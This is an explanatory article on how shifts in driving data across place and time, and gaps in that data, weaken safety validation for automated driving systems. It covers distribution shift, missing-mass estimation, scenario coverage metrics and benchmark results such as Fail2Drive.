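# Incomplete and changing datasets in automated driving: how shifts across place and time weaken safety validation

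## How driving data becomes a safety claim

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. Robotaxis, which carry passengers through cities, are the most familiar example. Developers build these systems largely from recorded driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record a car's surroundings, and people or software then label what the recordings show, such as cyclists and stop lines. Developers use much of the same data for validation, which means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. They cannot test a car on every street in every kind of weather, so they have to infer from recorded driving how safe the system will be in future driving.

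Using driving data to support a safety claim assumes that the conditions in which the data were collected resemble those in which the cars will operate. Suppose a company tests robotaxis from June to September in a dry city, then in December sends the same cars, with the same software, to a wet city further north. Even flawless summer records may be poor evidence of how safely the cars will drive there in winter. Researchers call the general problem distribution shift, a difference between the probabilities that produced the data and those that hold in operation.

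### Where the car may drive, and where it will

Before testing, the company has to state the conditions it designed the car for, including roads, weather, speeds and hours. These conditions make up the operational design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a toy example with three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, up to 60 km/h. Each statement constrains an attribute, such as road type or speed, whose value depends on time and place, so the statement is either true or false at any given time and place. A short list of such statements specifies a domain that may contain infinitely many situations.

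Conditions can also depend on one another. *Road Vehicles* (2022), ISO's draft international standard for describing such domains, gives the example of a car that may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry and at 40 km/h in rain. Another of its examples is a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour. We will assume that the robotaxi has both limits.

The target operational domain is the set of conditions that the deployed car encounters. According to the ISO draft, it may include conditions outside the design domain. For example, a December downpour of 6 mm an hour is outside the design domain, so the car should detect that it is leaving that domain and stop safely, or slow to a more cautious mode if it has one. Drizzle at dusk is inside the design domain, so the car keeps driving, even though the summer tests hardly covered those conditions.

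A design domain lists the conditions a system may meet but not how often they occur. A dry city and a wet one can satisfy the same specification on most days of the year, even though a car drives through far more hours of drizzle in the wet one. Any claim about a failure rate needs these frequencies, so the target operational domain has to include them along with the conditions.

A safety case ties limits, tests and conditions together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, lay theirs out as claims, arguments and evidence, and break a safety target for the whole machine into requirements for its learned parts. For the robotaxi, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe in the wet city,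 within its design domain. That would rest on a claim that its pedestrian detector misses acceptably few people, which would in turn rest on a test result. The test result supports the detector claim only if the test images resemble what the detector will see, an assumption that often goes unstated. The first global regulation for driverless systems also takes a safety-case approach, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

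### One July drive and its uses

Suppose a robotaxi records a forty-minute drive in the dry city on a July afternoon. During the drive, a cyclist swerves round a parked van and the robotaxi brakes. The company can use the recording in several ways, each of which supports a different claim.

Developers can use driving data to train a model. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, which the industry calls a data flywheel. Engineers collect drives, select the useful ones, label them, train a model and put it on the road. When the model makes mistakes there, they relabel those cases and train again. If a drive in the training set includes a cyclist, it shows only that the model had the chance to learn from that example, and other data are needed to test whether it did.

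Developers hold some drives back for testing. The model's error rate on these drives supports the claim that it will err at about the same rate on other driving collected in the same way. The claim holds only if the test drives are independent of the training drives, which is easy to get wrong. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn that nearly identical images from one sequence can end up in both the training and test sets. They point to Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes that avoids this because its makers assigned each city to only one set.

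A recording is also limited as a test of driving because the road users in it can't react to the new software. If the software would have braked half a second earlier, the recorded cyclist still does what he did in the original drive. This is called an open-loop test because it compares a plan with a recording without letting the plan change what happens next.

To get round that, engineers extract the swerve from the log and turn it into a scenario for a simulator, where the car's actions change what it meets next (a closed-loop test). They can then vary the cyclist's speed or narrow the street. Scenarios can also be built without a log. The ISO draft combines part of the design domain with a desired behaviour of the car and the behaviour of the traffic around it, then refines the result into concrete cases. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) does this systematically, crossing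 21 driving behaviours with the parameters of the design domain to obtain families of tests. Passing these tests supports the claim that the car handles the situations they cover, provided the simulated cyclists and tyres behave like real ones. A scenario library does not show how often those situations arise unless somebody attaches frequencies to it.

Finally, the July drive adds a few miles and no crashes to the company's road record. If nobody sat at the wheel, those miles count as rider-only. A crash rate from rider-only miles needs no simulator or image labels, because it directly counts the outcome people care about. It supports a claim about this software on these roads in these months. Crashes are rare, so estimating the rate takes a great many miles.

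Training and evaluation increasingly use different datasets. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert et al., 2026) describes a split between huge, automatically labelled collections for training and small, carefully curated ones for evaluation, which are often chosen for rare events. It distinguishes a data problem, where nobody can build a capable model for lack of examples, from an evaluation problem, where the model exists but nobody can measure it conclusively. The company may well have only an evaluation problem in the wet city. Its cars might drive well in drizzle, but its summer records could not show it.

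### The failure rate depends on a distribution

The gap between the test and the claim is easiest to see in a formula. Let x be a situation as the system receives it, y the right response, and f the software, which answers x with f(x). A loss function L scores the answer: 0 if it is acceptable and 1 if it is a failure. Let P be a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), with density p. The expected failure rate of f under P is then

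R_P(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)] = ∫ L(f(x), y) p(x, y) dx dy.

This is the standard "risk functional" of machine learning, which *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sets out. Safety engineers usually think of risk as exposure times severity. P already includes exposure, so severity has to go into L, by assigning a higher loss to hitting a pedestrian than to scraping a kerb.

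The subscript matters. There is no such thing as the failure rate of f, only its failure rate under some distribution. Write D for the distribution that produced the test data, T for the one in the target operational domain, and S for the score measured on a finite test set. Then

R_T(f) − S = [R_T(f) − R_D(f)] + [R_D(f) − S].

Adding independent test drives from the dry summer shrinks the right bracket, which is sampling error, but leaves the left bracket unchanged. Ten more summers in the dry city would give a very precise estimate of R_D(f), but the safety claim is about R_T(f).

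In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) note that ordinary test accuracy assumes the test set represents the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in use. This assumption may fail because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the model does well in every category, including uncommon ones. Zhao and colleagues instead divide the inputs into small cells and express the overall failure rate as a weighted sum, multiplying each cell's failure rate by the probability that an input falls in that cell.

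Suppose the robotaxi's junction crossings are divided into two cells, dry and wet, and the car makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100,000 crossings on dry roads and 10 of 100,000 on wet ones. In the summer tests, 95% of crossings are dry, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 per 100,000. In the wet city, 60% of crossings are wet, so the rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 per 100,000. The car makes dangerous errors more than four times as often in the wet city, even though its code and its error rate in each kind of weather have not changed.

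However, the sum is reliable only if the error rate in each cell stays the same over time. In July, "wet" may mean a warm shower in daylight, while in December it may mean glare on black asphalt at five in the afternoon. If the error rate differs between these conditions, the summer rate of 10 per 100,000 does not apply in December, and the cells need to be divided more finely.

### Missing situations and wrong proportions

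The wet city also has icy crossings, which the summer tests in the dry city did not include. Suppose 2% of crossings in the wet city are icy, 40% dry and 58% wet. The dry and wet crossings contribute 0.4 + 5.8 = 6.2 errors per 100,000 crossings. The summer tests provide no error rate for ice, so the total could be anywhere from 6.2, if the car never fails on ice, to about 2,006, if it always does.

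A shifted dataset contains the situations that occur, but in the wrong proportions or with answers that are no longer correct, while an incomplete dataset lacks some of those situations. If only the proportions are wrong, and the company knows the new ones, it can in principle reweight its old results, as in the two-cell example. But it has no results to reweight for a situation it never recorded. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the same obstacle in statistical terms: corrections for biased collection divide by the probability that a case gets into the data, which causes problems where that probability is zero.

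In practice the line is blurred. A dataset with one icy crossing is formally complete with respect to ice but nearly useless as evidence about it. Whether anything is missing also depends on how finely the situations are described, so any measure of coverage (the share of relevant situations that a dataset contains) depends on the description chosen.

If a situation is missing from the training data, the car may handle it worse, and testing won't reveal this if the test data lacks that situation too. For example, if both datasets were collected in the same summer, the car could drive badly on ice without this lowering its test score.

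More data will not fix every failure. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a traffic sign detector. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the detector may not learn the sign from a handful of training images. A detector can also fail to learn a particular sign because of how its developers tuned the training. The car can miss a sign in all three cases, but the remedies are, respectively, keeping the car within its design domain, collecting more images, and training the model differently.

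### Three kinds of shift

To say what exactly has shifted, statisticians factor the joint distribution. There are two ways to do it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct response to each input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, wet roads may be rare in July and common later in the year, but braking earlier on them is correct in any month. A covariate shift would not affect a model that responded correctly to every possible input. Real models handle some inputs better than others, and the shift can make the ones they handle badly more common.

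In a label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For a classifier of road users, y is the type of road user and x is its image. Suppose cyclists make up 30% of road users in the dry city and 10% in the wet city, the rest are pedestrians, and each type looks the same in both cities. If cyclists and pedestrians are equally likely to produce a particular blurred image, the probability that it shows a cyclist is 30% in the dry city and 10% in the wet city. A classifier that learned the dry city's proportions will therefore label too many road users as cyclists in the wet city.

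In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so a response that was correct for a given input can become wrong. In its pure form, P(x) stays the same. For example, if a city bans right turns on red without putting up signs at the junctions, the camera image doesn't change, but a car that could turn right on red the day before must now wait.

Strictly speaking, label shift also changes P(y|x), as the example of the blurred figure shows, but its distinguishing feature is that P(x|y) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore tie the definitions to the direction of causation. Label shift is the natural description when the class produces the input, as a cyclist produces an image of a cyclist, and covariate shift when the input determines the answer, as a traffic situation determines the right manoeuvre.

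"Drift" suggests time and "domain" suggests place, but either can cause any of the three.

| Change | By moving to another city | By staying while time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The new city has more wet streets | Autumn rain reaches the old city |
| Label shift | Cyclists make up a smaller share of road users | Fewer people cycle as winter comes |
| Change in the right response | The new city forbids right turns on red | The old city introduces the same ban |

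Concept drift is defined as a change in P(y|x) over time, but crossing a city boundary produces the same change in a single step. Real changes in driving conditions also mix types of shift. In winter, for example, the share of cyclists changes, and so does their appearance, because they wear rain capes.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change over time in the joint distribution, which includes covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class. An electric scooter in a city that had none would be an example, but under the definitions above it is primarily a missing situation, because an old dataset has become incomplete over time.

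The classification also depends on what x includes. If the software receives only camera images, the ban on turning is a change in P(y|x). If it also receives its location, the date and an up-to-date table of local rules, the right answer for that fuller input never changed, and the ban is instead a covariate shift towards inputs containing the new rule. This suggests a remedy. No amount of extra camera footage could resolve the change, but it becomes manageable once the system has the relevant fact.

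A software update replaces f with a new f′ but doesn't change the rain, the cyclists or the traffic law. The company's old evidence was about R_D(f), and its claim is now about R_T(f′), so the evidence can be out of date even if D and T are identical. A hardware change can also count as a shift in the data. If x stands for raw sensor data, installing a different camera changes P(x) even though nothing on the street has changed, and so does the ageing of an old camera.

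On the road, f and P are not fully separate either. A more hesitant f′ may lead other drivers to cut in, and the car then meets situations that were rare under f. An open-loop test cannot detect this because the recorded traffic does not react to the new software.

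## What the data leave out and how coverage is measured

In the earlier example, the company knew the wet city has icy crossings, so it could notice that its summer tests lacked them. It could not notice the absence of a situation nobody had thought of. Statisticians can estimate how much a record leaves out without knowing what the missing things are. Engineers more often check a record against a list of situations and report what share of the list appears in it.

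### Why rare situations stay missing

Suppose a type of event, such as a loose horse on the road, makes up a share p of all events, and events are independent. The chance that a record of n events contains no horse is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). If horses appear once in 10,000 events, that chance is 37% after 10,000 events and 5% after 30,000.

Any one rare type therefore turns up if the company keeps driving, but there are many rare types. Suppose 1,000 different types each occur once in a million events. A record of one million events will miss about 368 of them on average, and a record of two million will miss about 135. There may be far more types that occur once in ten million events, and two million events will miss about 82% of those. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, describe such distributions as heavy-tailed, with little or no data for many valid but rare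 states even if nothing has shifted between training and use.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate gives the total probability of all the types missing from a record. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it also carries Alan Turing's name. If f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among n events, the estimate is

M = f₁ / n.

If a log of 10,000 events contains 300 event types that each appear only once, there is about a 3% chance that the next event will be of a new type.

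Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. If we remove one event from the log and treat it as the next one to happen, it counts as new only if its type does not appear among the other 9,999 events, which is true only of the one-offs. Repeating this for every event gives 300 new types in 10,000 tries.

The 3% could belong to a handful of types or to thousands, and the estimate doesn't identify them or measure how dangerous they are. It is also too imprecise for safety work. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case expected squared error for n events is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, so the typical error for 10,000 events is at most about 0.8 percentage points. By comparison, the robotaxi in the earlier example made between 1 and 10 dangerous errors per 100,000 crossings. The company would need about six billion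 independent events to guarantee a typical error of 1 in 100,000 whatever the distribution.

A related method starts from the rarest type of scenario that the company wants to be sure it has seen. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every coupon in a set. The method adds an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to the known ones, then calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs to probably contain every category. If the imaginary category makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, a dataset needs about 30,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of including it. But if there were 1,000 hidden categories, each that rare, a dataset of that size would still miss about 50 of them.

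Both calculations depend on what counts as a type, so the same recordings can give different estimates. If the company describes its 10,000 events only by manoeuvre (turning, stopping, changing lane), every type occurs hundreds of times, f₁ is zero and the estimate is 0%. Adding the weather, the light, the road layout and the road users present might produce the 300 one-offs. Adding exact speeds and distances would make every event unique and raise the estimate to 100%.

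Pal and colleagues measured this effect with data from wearable motion sensors. They considered types with too few examples as well as types that never occur, and called the total probability of all these types the blind-spot mass. Describing the data by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity raised that to 78, and the share with too little support grew. With a still finer description, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

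They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions, though sorting so few patients by diagnosis code would leave few under each code in any case. They estimated each state's probability from its observed frequency, which gives a state that never occurred a probability of zero. Their figures therefore reflect states with little data but omit those with none. Neither dataset involved driving, but the effect of a finer description does not depend on the subject.

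### Correlated drives and changing roads

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that events are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Entries in a driving log are not independent, because a car stays in the same situation for a while. Suppose the log has one entry per second and a cyclist swerves for five seconds. The log then has five entries of that type, so the type no longer counts as a one-off and the estimate of what is missing falls, even though the car met only one such cyclist.

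Pananjady and colleagues give an example in which the Good-Turing estimate is far too low. A sequence stays in its current state with probability 1 − p and otherwise picks a state at random from a very large number of equally likely ones. A state can appear exactly once only if the sequence has just changed, so the expected estimate is at most p. If p is 1%, the estimate averages no more than 1%, while unseen states hold at least three quarters of the probability. A longer record does not fix this if the number of states is large enough relative to the record's length.

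To address this, they leave out a window of entries around each event and check whether the event's type appears anywhere else in the log. The window must be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how many entries it takes for the sequence to stop depending on where it started. The squared error then shrinks approximately in proportion to the mixing time divided by the number of entries in the log. With a mixing time of 100 entries, a log of 10,000 entries is about as informative as 100 independent observations.

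A window of a few minutes would be long enough to account for the cyclist, but not for a fortnight of dry weather or for roadworks that the same fleet passes every day for a month. To account for the seasons, the window would have to be longer than the company's whole summer record.

The windowed estimate still assumes that the process generating the events stays the same. A July estimate of a 3% chance that the next event will be a new type applies to the dry city's summer traffic. The chance could be far higher in the wet city in December, or in the dry city itself if a scooter rental company arrives in August, and no one could tell this from the July log.

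### How complete is a set of braking events?

A dataset can include a type of event and still cover it poorly. Forty recordings of braking, for example, may not show the full range of how hard people brake and from what speeds. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure this coverage.

They first divide recorded driving into activities, such as braking or changing lane, and describe each activity with a few numbers. For braking, they use the average deceleration, the drop in speed and the final speed. From n braking events they then estimate a probability density, which gives the relative frequency of each combination of the three numbers. They do this by placing a smooth bump at each recorded event and adding up the bumps. If f is the true density and f̂ is the estimate, the expected error is

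MISE(n) = E ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x; n))² dx.

This is the mean integrated squared error, and a smaller value means more complete data. Nobody knows f, so de Gelder and colleagues replace this with a quantity that they can calculate from the estimate:

J(n) = (h⁴/4) ∫ (∇²f̂(x; n))² dx + μ/(n h^d).

Here h is the width of the bumps, d is the number of parameters and μ is a constant. The integral represents detail that wide bumps smooth away, and μ/(n h^d) represents the random error from having few events. On artificial data with a known density, J followed the true error but was always somewhat higher, so relying on it tends to mean collecting more data than necessary.

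De Gelder and colleagues then applied it to about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. With an example threshold of 0.003 for J, about 800 events are enough if deceleration is independent of the two speed parameters. If all three parameters depend on one another, they extrapolate that about 28,000 events are needed, ten times as many as they had. They note that the correlation is fairly low but not zero, so it is unclear from the recordings which assumption to use.

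In the fully dependent case, J falls as n^(−0.18), so halving it takes about 47 times as much data. The suggested threshold for studying edge cases is about 0.001. Extending the fitted curve to that threshold gives roughly 13 million braking events, but an extrapolation so far beyond 2,800 points deserves little trust.

Another problem for safety is that J mostly reflects how well the data describe ordinary braking, because squared error is largest where the density is large. Emergency stops are so rare that a badly wrong estimate of their frequency hardly changes J. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that some users will care more about which values are possible than about how likely each one is, which would require a different measure. They leave missing scenario classes to future work and compare that problem to estimating the number of unseen species.

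### What 100% coverage means

J reaches zero only with infinite data, so nobody can use it to report that a dataset is complete. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) proposed coverage percentages that could realistically reach 100. They tested them on HighD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the "ego" vehicle, the one whose surroundings are analysed, and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as cutting in and overtaking.

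Their tag-based metric measures how well the scenarios cover a design domain. A tag is a label for some feature of a scenario, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle at the left side. Let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and let n be the number of examples required for each combination. With |L| tags and |C| categories,

Coverage(n) = [1/(n |L| |C|)] Σ_L Σ_C min(n, N(L, C)).

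The minimum caps the count for each combination at n, so common combinations cannot make up for rare ones. With 18 tags and ten categories, there are 180 combinations. HighD reaches 100% at n = 10 because even the rarest combination occurs 12 times. In that combination, the ego vehicle changes lane with another vehicle behind it while some vehicle moves to the right. At n = 100, the full set of tags no longer gives 100%.

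The 18 tags describe vehicle types, positions, relative speeds and movements. None describes rain or darkness, so the 100% does not measure coverage of either.

The other metrics measure how much of the recorded driving the scenario categories account for. The time-based metric is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75% for HighD. In the remaining moments there was often no vehicle ahead, and adding a category called "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" raised the share to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues point out that using just two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100%.

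An actor-based version, which measures the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario, is harder to satisfy in this way. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, it reached 100% only within 10 metres, because the scenario categories ignore the car two ahead. A further version also checks whether each vehicle is part of a scenario for the whole time it is nearby. These figures can still be misleading, because falsely detected scenarios raise them.

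A long list of features creates the opposite problem. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives an example in which three yes-or-no features produce eight possible classes, so a database containing one class has 12.5% coverage. Ten independent features produce 1,024 classes and twenty produce over a million, most of which no fleet will ever record. Some classes are impossible, such as overtaking where there is only one lane. The method removes these by using trees of dependent features, but someone still has to decide which features belong in the tree.

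### Presence and proportion

A dataset can contain every category but in the wrong proportions. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, lists completeness and representativeness as separate properties. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a 2026 doctoral proposal by Rabe that has no results yet, goes further by separating whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the distribution of the data represents the design domain without bias.

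One way to measure the mismatch in proportions is the total variation distance. If category i has share π_i in the test suite and θ_i on the road, the distance is

D = ½ Σ_i |π_i − θ_i|.

D runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. In the earlier example, 95% of crossings were dry in the summer tests and 40% were dry in the wet city, so D is 0.55.

The company does not know θ exactly, because it has only a limited sample of the roads on which it will drive. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, therefore report D as an interval. They combine an initial guess y_i with field counts k_i, and estimate each share as

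θ_i = (n₀ y_i + k_i)/(n₀ + n),

where n is the number of field observations and n₀ is the number of observations that the guess is worth. Suppose the guess is that 10% of driving takes place on rainy nights, and 30 of 200 field observations do. The estimate is 14.9% if the guess is worth 5 observations and 14.5% if it is worth 20. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the whole range of n₀ from 5 to 20, which gives a range for D. If the range is wide, the company needs more field data.

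Their worked example splits weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed two ways each, giving 32 categories. They generate a suite of 1,600 scenarios with deliberately added bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic. D is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they conclude that the suite is highly representative.

The example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues shows how to do the calculation, but it does not test whether the method can detect an unrepresentative suite. The distances they report shrink almost exactly in proportion to n₀, which happens only if the field data have the same proportions as the suite. The example appears to use the suite's own counts as the field observations, which would guarantee a tiny distance. The method also assumes that scenarios are independent, and they leave correlated scenarios to later work.

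Test data can have a serious gap even when the distance D is small. Suppose the company corrects its test mixture to 40% dry and 60% wet, but still has no ice. The wet city has 40% dry, 58% wet and 2% icy crossings, so D is only 0.02. As before, the failure rate could be anywhere from 6.2 to about 2,006 per 100,000 crossings. In general, if the error rate within each category stays the same, the overall rate can change by as much as D, so a distance of 0.0045 would allow a change of 450 per 100,000.

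A small distance isn't always desirable either, because a test suite that copied the proportions of normal driving would consist mostly of uneventful trips. Testers have good reason to include dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal driving, as long as they weight the results to correct for this before calculating a failure rate.

### Hundreds of public datasets, few of them used

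A company or laboratory that finds a gap in its data may not need to collect more, because someone else may already have recorded what it lacks. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed public driving datasets in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*. They collected more than 26,000 papers that cite at least one of five well-known datasets, used a language model to pick out those that seemed to introduce new real-world driving data, and checked the results by hand. They found more than 600 datasets published since 2012 (647 according to the main text, 642 according to the appendix), from nearly 50 countries across every inhabited continent. The search would have missed any dataset whose paper cited none of the five.

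Researchers make little use of this variety. A few datasets receive the overwhelming majority of citations, and work concentrates on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which together cover a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. China has produced the most datasets, but American and German ones have the most citations. Yoo and colleagues note that citations are an imperfect measure of use, since people sometimes cite datasets they haven't used or fail to cite ones they have.

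Researchers may also have good reasons for their choices, since many of the neglected datasets are small or coarsely labeled, and some have dead download links. Yoo and colleagues accept that quality partly explains the neglect, but argue that nobody has a systematic way to tell the poor datasets from the merely obscure ones. Some companies have begun to release broader collections, such as NVIDIA's, which covers 25 countries in Europe and North America.

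Yoo and colleagues ran a recent driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, on recordings from India and from northern Europe in bad weather to see whether the neglected data contain anything new. The model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered most. These are selected examples without a failure rate, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

In another test, they asked models that process both images and text to label the weather in 800 frames. The best documented of these, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised light fog in 56% of daytime frames and 9% of night-time ones. It also labelled 53 of 200 clear frames as snow, usually when it described the road as snow-covered. If a company used this model to tag its recordings, its coverage figures would omit most of its foggy nights and include snowfall it had never recorded.

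### Looking for gaps and filling them with synthetic data

In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kassel propose starting from safety requirements instead of from whatever data exist. They describe the design domain with variables such as time of day, weather and distance to a pedestrian. Each combination of values defines a subgroup of images. A subgroup may be missing altogether, have too few examples of one class, such as pedestrians, or contain pedestrians who all look alike.

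For each subgroup, they require the model's performance s to reach a target τ with high probability:

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α.

The condition can fail for two reasons. The company may have too few examples to estimate performance, in which case it needs more test data. Or it may have enough examples to confirm that the model performs badly, in which case it needs to change the training data or the model. Counting the images in each category is not enough to tell which reason applies.

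The search begins with a trained model and a test set built to match the requirements. Real recordings rarely contain enough examples of rare subgroups, so the researchers generate synthetic images for them. They also cannot test every combination of conditions, since ten variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations. Instead, they use combinatorial testing, which requires only that every pair of values, or every triple for critical variables, appears in some test. The ten variables have 405 pairs of values, and a few dozen tests can include them all. However, tests designed around pairs may miss a failure that occurs only when rain, dusk and a crouching child are all present.

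Once they find a weakness, they generate training images for that subgroup, mix them with real ones, retrain the model and test again. The article describes a concept and contains no measurements, so it is unknown how much the loop improves a detector.

The case for synthetic data is strong where real data are dangerous or slow to collect. Researchers should not have a real child run in front of a moving car, but a simulator can produce that scene a thousand times at different speeds and in different light. The scenes don't need to be labeled by hand because the software placed every object. A simulator can also vary one factor at a time, which is nearly impossible on a street.

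A model trained on simulated images may do worse in the real world because those images differ from camera images. Moustafa and colleagues call this the domain gap and recommend mixing in real data. Another technique is to vary the simulated textures and lighting so widely that the model cannot rely on any particular look.

A harder objection to answer is that engineers can generate only what they have thought to specify. Synthetic ice fills a gap the company already knows about, but it doesn't cover the unlisted types behind the 3% in the Good-Turing example or show how often ice occurs. A thousand synthetic crossings would also raise the coverage score for ice to 100% without adding any evidence about real ice.

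### Does high coverage imply safety?

Let M be the share of operation outside the covered types, and let r be the failure rate within the covered types. The overall failure rate is then at most r + M, so a company that could make both M and r small would have a real argument from coverage to safety.

M has to be a probability over actual driving, but the coverage scores above are mostly shares of a list. A dataset that contains 99% of the listed combinations may still lack the one that makes up a fifth of winter driving. The argument also depends on r holding for new examples of a covered type, and *Fail2Drive* gives reason to doubt that it will.

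*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One route in each pair uses standard CARLA situations, which the models encountered in training. The other has the same location and traffic but includes a change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a construction site without its usual warning sign. The changes fall into 17 classes, and all tests are closed-loop.

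Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models. Six are end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data into a planned path. The seventh, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. The table gives the percentage of routes each model completed successfully, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
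| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | Exact simulator state | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

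The learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate on average, or about 15 percentage points. The rule-based program lost almost nothing, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new situations. Its score therefore shows that the altered routes are solvable, but is not evidence that hand-written rules handle unexpected situations better.

Construction sites show why coverage does not establish safety. CARLA's standard scenarios include them, so a tag-based metric would count them as covered. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0, even though it still received the position of everything on the road. This score combines the success rate with CARLA's driving score, which penalises infractions. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign. Both models had apparently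 learned to change lane in response to particular objects rather than to the blocked lane.

The four strongest models did only slightly worse when they had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar, losing 7.2% of their combined score on average. They lost about 34% when they had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and 53.6% when the situation called for new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

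The 53.6% figure reflects both the novelty of the situation and its greater difficulty, because the altered route in those pairs adds a demand that the familiar one lacks. For example, a route with a wall across the road is paired with one that has no obstacle. The construction-site changes are a cleaner comparison, since both routes contain a site that the car must pass.

These tests all took place in one simulated town, on routes averaging 219 metres, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the losses carry over to real roads. They also chose the changes to expose weaknesses, and included uncommon hazards such as walls painted with pictures of roads, so the losses are not failure rates for any real operation.

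A company could respond by adding "construction site without cones" to its list and collecting examples, which would be worth doing. Its coverage score would fall until it had them. But the score had been 100% while the weakness existed, and someone found the weakness only by removing the cones.

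## Testing in new places

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker and colleagues changed one part of a familiar route at a time. When a company moves its robotaxis to another city, many things change at once, and the company wants to know beforehand how much worse the cars will drive. One way to estimate this is to test the model on recordings from places not in its training data. Many standard tests instead use scenes from the same streets as the training scenes.

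### What changes with the place

Road layout can matter more than distance from the training sites. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, tested a route planner on three maps from Aichi Prefecture, Japan, that were not in its training data. For each eight-second plan, they measured the largest sideways distance from the line of the starting lane. The average was 4.5 m on a research campus, 4.8 m in a suburb and 31.9 m in an open park. All four training sites had paired lanes running in opposite directions, while the park had a different layout. The measure is crude because a correct turn also counts as sideways movement, and the three maps had only 24 scenes in total. Still, all three places are in the same prefecture, and the planner had serious difficulty only in the park.

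Some places also require a different response to the same scene. Cars keep right in Boston and left in Singapore, so a position that is correct in one city is dangerous in the other. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) mirrors recordings from Singapore so that traffic keeps right. This removes the difference in driving side but not the city's other differences.

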